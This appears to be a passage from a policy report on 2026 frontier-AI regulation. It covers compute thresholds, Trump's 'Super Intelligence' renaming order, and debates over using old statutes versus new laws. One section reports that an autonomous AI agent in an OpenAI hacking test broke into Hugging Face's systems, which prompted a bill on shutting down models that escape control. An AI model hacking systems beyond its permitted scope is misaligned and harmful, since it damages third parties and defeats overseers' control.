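Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If a worrying level of hacking skill took 10²⁶ operations to reach in January 2026, at that rate it would take an eighth as much in January 2028, well below the Californian threshold, and about 3 × 10²⁴ by May 2029, below the European one too.

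A fixed threshold can also catch models that are no longer near the frontier. Training GPT-4 took roughly twice the EU's compute threshold, so a developer that used the same amount today would exceed it with a model far behind the best. The developer could ask the Commission to set the presumption aside, but that takes lawyers and time.

Developers also use more of their computing after the main training run. SB 53 counts some of this, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The definition still depends on training stopping at some point, because a model that kept learning from its users would have no final total to count.

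Computation spent on answering doesn't count in any of these laws. If one attempt at a hard problem takes 10¹⁵ operations, a user can pay a little over a dollar, at the prices above, to have the model make a thousand attempts, then keep the best one. Without any change to its training, a model that usually fails can then usually succeed, provided that someone can recognise a right answer. In hacking, a working attack is easy to recognise.

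Despite these weaknesses as a measure of danger, a compute threshold can still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against chips and electricity bills, so the number is easy to get and hard to dispute. Its roughness matters much more in California, where SB 53 lets nobody examine a model below the threshold, than in the EU, where the Commission can.

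### What the repairs cost

The simplest fix is to let someone update the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have a few months in which to object. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions need changing, but the legislature has to pass any change. The European method is quicker but gives developers less certainty, because a laboratory could begin a long training run under one threshold and finish it under another. Congress could give a federal agency a similar power even after *Loper Bright*, if the statute did so expressly.

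Testing what a model can do gets closer to the actual worry. The law firm Alston & Bird expects the classified benchmark under Trump's order to determine in practice which frontier models are covered. Secrecy helps because a published test would show attackers what to ask for and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But it also means developers can't work out in advance whether their models will count, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike. That matters after the dispute over Fable 5. A writer in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, asked how much technical judgment a republic should hand to its "security bureaucracy".

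A capability test also comes late, because there is nothing to test until training is well under way. The result depends on the testers too, since the same model scores higher with better tools and more attempts. Trump's order covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) suggests that similar schemes could follow for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

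An authority can instead name the models one by one. The Commission can designate a model with systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, its test results and how many people use it, and it has to publish the list. Listing would solve the problem of B, and it can be fast. But before the decision a developer has little idea whether its model will be listed, and the authority needs staff who can spot an unlisted model in time. Officials can also abuse this power more easily than a numerical threshold, because they choose the target. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was in effect a list of two models with no published criteria. The Act at least has written criteria and lets a provider ask for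 a reassessment after six months.

The last repair is to regulate the company instead of the model, as California and New York partly do with their revenue tests. Revenue is recorded in a company's accounts, doesn't change when engineers find a better training method, and can't be reduced by splitting a training run in two. A law that relied on company size alone could also cover models that a laboratory never sells, which the AI Act struggles to reach. SB 53 still covers a large company only if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But revenue is an odd measure of danger. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would escape the main duties, as does the start-up that made B, even if B is nearly as capable as A. Lawmakers accept this because they want to spare small firms paperwork, which is a reasonable aim but unrelated to B's capabilities.

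### A new label on an old definition

On 29 September 2026, President Trump changed a term without changing its definition. Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

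The order gives Super Intelligence the same meaning as an existing statutory term, which the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* defines as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition dates from a 2020 act and was meant to be broad. It covers spam filters, so they count as Super Intelligence under the order.

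Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the administration justifies the change by saying current systems far exceed what people had in mind when the phrase "artificial intelligence" came into use. That is a fair description of frontier models but a poor reason to rename the whole category, most of which is ordinary software.

The executive order renaming AI “super intelligence” has almost no immediate legal effect. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants remain unchanged. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches and job titles but to preserve legal language.

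Problems are more likely to come from documents that agencies write from now on. Lawyers usually assume that a drafter who changes a word means something different. If a 2025 contract has a clause on "AI" and a 2027 amendment adds one on "Super Intelligence", a supplier could argue that the second covers only very advanced systems. Repeating the order's cross-reference in the amendment would defeat that argument, but a careless drafter will leave it out. Wiley also warns that federal wording may drift away from state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella found federal web pages that use both terms, including a State Department page that announces a Super Intelligence effort and then refers to "AI" four times.

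Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new label was already a term of art, usually for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and he plainly doesn't mean ordinary AI such as spam filters. A bill on the subject will now need to define the word carefully, because the executive branch applies it to all AI. Representative Ted Lieu has said Congress will keep "SI" for models close to the older meaning.

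The part of the order that could change the law required the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence by 28 November, and possibly changes to the definition of artificial intelligence. Congress would have to pass any new definition. Wiley expects the proposal to affect related laws, including those that authorize federal work on AI standards and research. A bill presented as a change of name could therefore narrow or widen what those laws cover.

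## Does reusing old law speed up AI safety rules or delay new ones?

California, New York and the EU have passed laws written for frontier models, but Congress has not. Meanwhile, federal officials have applied older export and procurement statutes to AI developers. People disagree about whether using these statutes will lead Congress to pass an AI law sooner or remove the pressure to pass one.

### Use existing law first

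President Trump is the most powerful defender of relying on existing law. On 14 September 2026 he posted that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His administration's policy framework would create no new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

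Existing law already covers some of the conduct that worries people, without any stretching of its terms. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the hacker used an AI model. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that Trump's order of 2 June told prosecutors to prioritise hacking with AI under existing computer crime and fraud laws, and created no new offences.

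*Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014), by the law professors Jody Freeman and David Spence, makes the best scholarly case for giving agencies more freedom to apply old statutes to new problems. Freeman and Spence studied how the Environmental Protection Agency used a 1970 statute to deal with greenhouse gases and how the federal energy regulator used a 1935 statute to deal with modern electricity markets. Congress had become so polarised that it seldom updated such laws. They found that the agencies moved cautiously and paid attention to what judges, the president and the current Congress would tolerate. They concluded that agencies are better than judges at adapting old statutes, and that courts should defer to agencies more when Congress doesn't update the law.

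But the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. The two agencies had also worked mostly through public rules, which people could comment on and challenge in court. The argument therefore supports careful reuse of old statutes much better than it supports a private letter to one company.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police", so the government doesn't need to tell them to slow down. People who share that view see existing law more as a reason not to write new rules than as a first step toward them.

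### Old powers lack standards

Three days after the June letter that cut off two Anthropic models, Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off. The R Street Institute worried that any later administration could aim the same kind of order at a company it found inconvenient, without having to demonstrate harm. The institute also observed that the letter amounted to the compulsory clearance that Trump's order had ruled out ten days earlier.

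Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much stricter rules than R Street does, but his complaint overlaps with theirs. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the letter, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse before an army fells his forest. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that outside assessors found too risky, but he also asked for protection against political favouritism.

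The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses showed in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that the common complaint about law falling behind technology covers several different problems. A new technology may need a special rule, or an old rule may be unclear in the new case, cover too much or too little, or be obsolete. The June dispute combined at least three of these problems. It was unclear whether the export rules covered hosted models, the rules fitted the risk badly, and no federal law required a safety test before release. Stretching an old term can remove the uncertainty, at least until a judge rejects the new reading, but it rarely fixes a bad fit and seldom supplies a rule designed for the new risk.

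In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard separate uncertainty about how existing law applies from uncertainty about whether the result is desirable and which institution should decide. They also argue that an analogy draws attention to some features of a technology and hides others, and is hard to dislodge once lawyers get used to it. When Commerce treated hosted access as an export, it restricted access, but the analogy also meant that Commerce would decide, that nationality would matter, and that the company would have little chance of a hearing in court. A legislature could have considered each of those choices separately.

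### A bridge with an end date

Old law could also apply for a fixed period while Congress writes something better. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, comes closest to this view, though neither he nor Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, asked for an end date. Hawley told Roll Call he was glad that the administration was already testing models informally, and added, "I'd like to put a little more process around it." His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Tillis would let the industry write its own rules first and then put some of them into law.

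Two terms from political science help explain why a date might matter. Jacob Hacker, Paul Pierson and Kathleen Thelen use "drift" for a rule that stays the same while the world around it changes, as when inflation erodes a minimum wage. "Conversion" means applying an old rule to a new purpose, as American courts did when they used an 1890 law against business monopolies on trade unions. The Commerce Department's old opinions on remote use of software had drifted, and the June letter was a conversion.

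Both tend to happen where the rule is hard to amend, and they attract less attention than a vote. Afterwards, whoever benefits has a reason to resist an amendment. An official who can already stop a model by sending a letter doesn't need Congress to act, unless that power expires in a year.

The 90-day radio licences of December 1926 were a stopgap of this kind, and Congress passed a permanent law in February 1927. The Bureau of Industry and Security's temporary class for new items likewise lapses after a year unless the agency extends or replaces it.

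The history of export law is less encouraging. After the main statute lapsed in 1994, presidents kept the rules in force under emergency powers, and Congress passed no lasting replacement until 2018. An end date can also leave a gap. According to Arnold & Porter, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed in 2025, and Congress then renewed it only until 30 September 2026.

### What Congress and the White House did after June

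In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had been running an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in that headline. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to comply. In some emergencies, including loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The department's cybersecurity agency would later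 decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so the bill would pass without those definitions.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, negotiated an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. It would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary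 could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

The draft Senate bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Negotiators also disagreed over who would run the safety tests and had not published any text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

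By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that without agreement between the parties, any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

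Also on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time of the signing that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

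In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's. He also proposed letting the government block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The wait would apply inside the laboratory, before any product reaches customers. The plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

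Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills, including those on kill switches, were still in committee in December, and that members of Congress were already discussing what the next Congress would do. It also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

### Did the June letter prompt any of this?

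The Lieu–Moran bill provides the best evidence that it did. Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and the June letter lacked process. Roll Call's report on the bill cited both the letter and the OpenAI incident as background. The Senate draft's right to go to court would also have addressed a complaint about June, though court review is so common in American regulation that negotiators might have included it anyway.

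The July incident explains more of the content of Lieu's bill than the Commerce Department's export order does. The bill is about systems that escape control, while the department was worried about people misusing a model through a gap in its filters. An export order against foreign customers would have done nothing about a test inside OpenAI. The incident came about a week before the bill, but a bill with two levels of penalty and instructions for new regulations usually takes longer than that to write, so the incident may have affected the date of the announcement more than the decision to draft the bill.

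The export letter looks less important for the September talks. In her two reports, Rozen attributes the pressure on Congress to AI agents that had hacked outside systems and to warnings from researchers who had left AI companies, including Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Industry leaders had also called for a slower pace, and AI-related shares fell. She doesn't mention the letter. A few weeks after it was sent, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI that was due before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, so the letter hadn't made AI safety urgent for him.

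Amodei's case is the clearest, because he was already asking for a power to block models when he received the letter. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that in September he said he wanted to slow down because of AI systems' growing part in building their successors and because of the Hugging Face incident. Old statutes may still have influenced the safeguards he wanted. By June the Pentagon had used procurement law to exclude his company, which may have made him think about favouritism.

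### Did old powers take the place of a new law?

Trump's post of 14 September is the most direct evidence that old laws delayed new ones. Rozen reported that Trump considered existing powers adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. An old power thus served as an argument against a new one, as the theory of conversion would predict. But Trump had also called fears about AI a "hoax", so he might have opposed the bill even if the government had no such powers. He also didn't mention export law.

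The accord did not cause the Senate talks to fail. Everett and Gold published their report before dawn on the day of the signing, and Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties. Negotiators also had little time, because the House planned to sit for only one week before the elections and the Senate for three. The accord may have made it easier for Republicans to stop pursuing a law. It may also help a later law pass, because companies that have already hired auditors have less reason to fight a statute that requires them.

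The June letter may have helped produce the accord. In July the head of the export bureau warned that other companies could face limits too, and four days before the signing a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. After both events, companies might well have preferred a voluntary promise to another order. But no signatory has given this as its reason, and the accord also suited firms that wanted to reassure the public.

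Export law has hardly changed in response. The export bills before the Senate in September dealt with chips and chipmaking machines, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A House committee had approved a version of one of them 42 to 0 in March, three months before the letter.

The order of events can rule out some explanations, such as that the accord ended the Senate talks, but it can't show what Congress would have done if Commerce had never sent the letter. Too much happened between July and September, and most of it pushed in the same direction. The letter was also a weak test of whether old powers remove the pressure to legislate, because Commerce withdrew it after 18 days and left no rule in place for Congress to rely on. Six months is a short time to judge by, since Congress took nine years to respond to the Supreme Court's tobacco ruling.

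### How long each route took

| Route | Start | Result by early December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter to Anthropic | Amazon's finding, about 11 June | Two models off for 18 days; no general rule | About a day |
| Voluntary testing before release | Executive order, 2 June | A framework that officials reviewed with four companies in early August | Two months |
| White House accord | Signing, 29 September | Promises, the first due on 31 December | Three months to the first deadline |
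| Lieu–Moran bill | Introduction, 23 July | In committee | More than four months so far |
| Senate duty of care bill | Reported as imminent, 10 September | No agreement | Talks stalled after 19 days |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | Binding duties since January 2026 | About a year |

*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) gives the date for the testing framework. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against China. That version would have asked for models up to 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to 30. The same objection that the Senate bill faced therefore delayed and narrowed even a voluntary scheme.

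The letter looks faster partly because the comparison leaves out the time spent setting up export controls. Commerce could act in a day because Congress had passed the export statute in 2018 and the department had spent decades building regulations and a licensing office. Congress would have to pass the Lieu–Moran bill only once. If it did, and the cybersecurity agency finished its rules, an order to shut down a model could be as quick as a letter, and it would cover American users as well as foreign ones.

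SB 53 shows that this step doesn't have to take years. Legislating is easier in California because one party controls both chambers and the governor's office, and the legislature had already debated a stricter bill in 2024. The Senate draft would have blocked some state laws of this kind, so federal legislation, the slowest route, could have undone part of what a state had achieved faster.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, four weeks before the companies' deadline for minimum standards. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.
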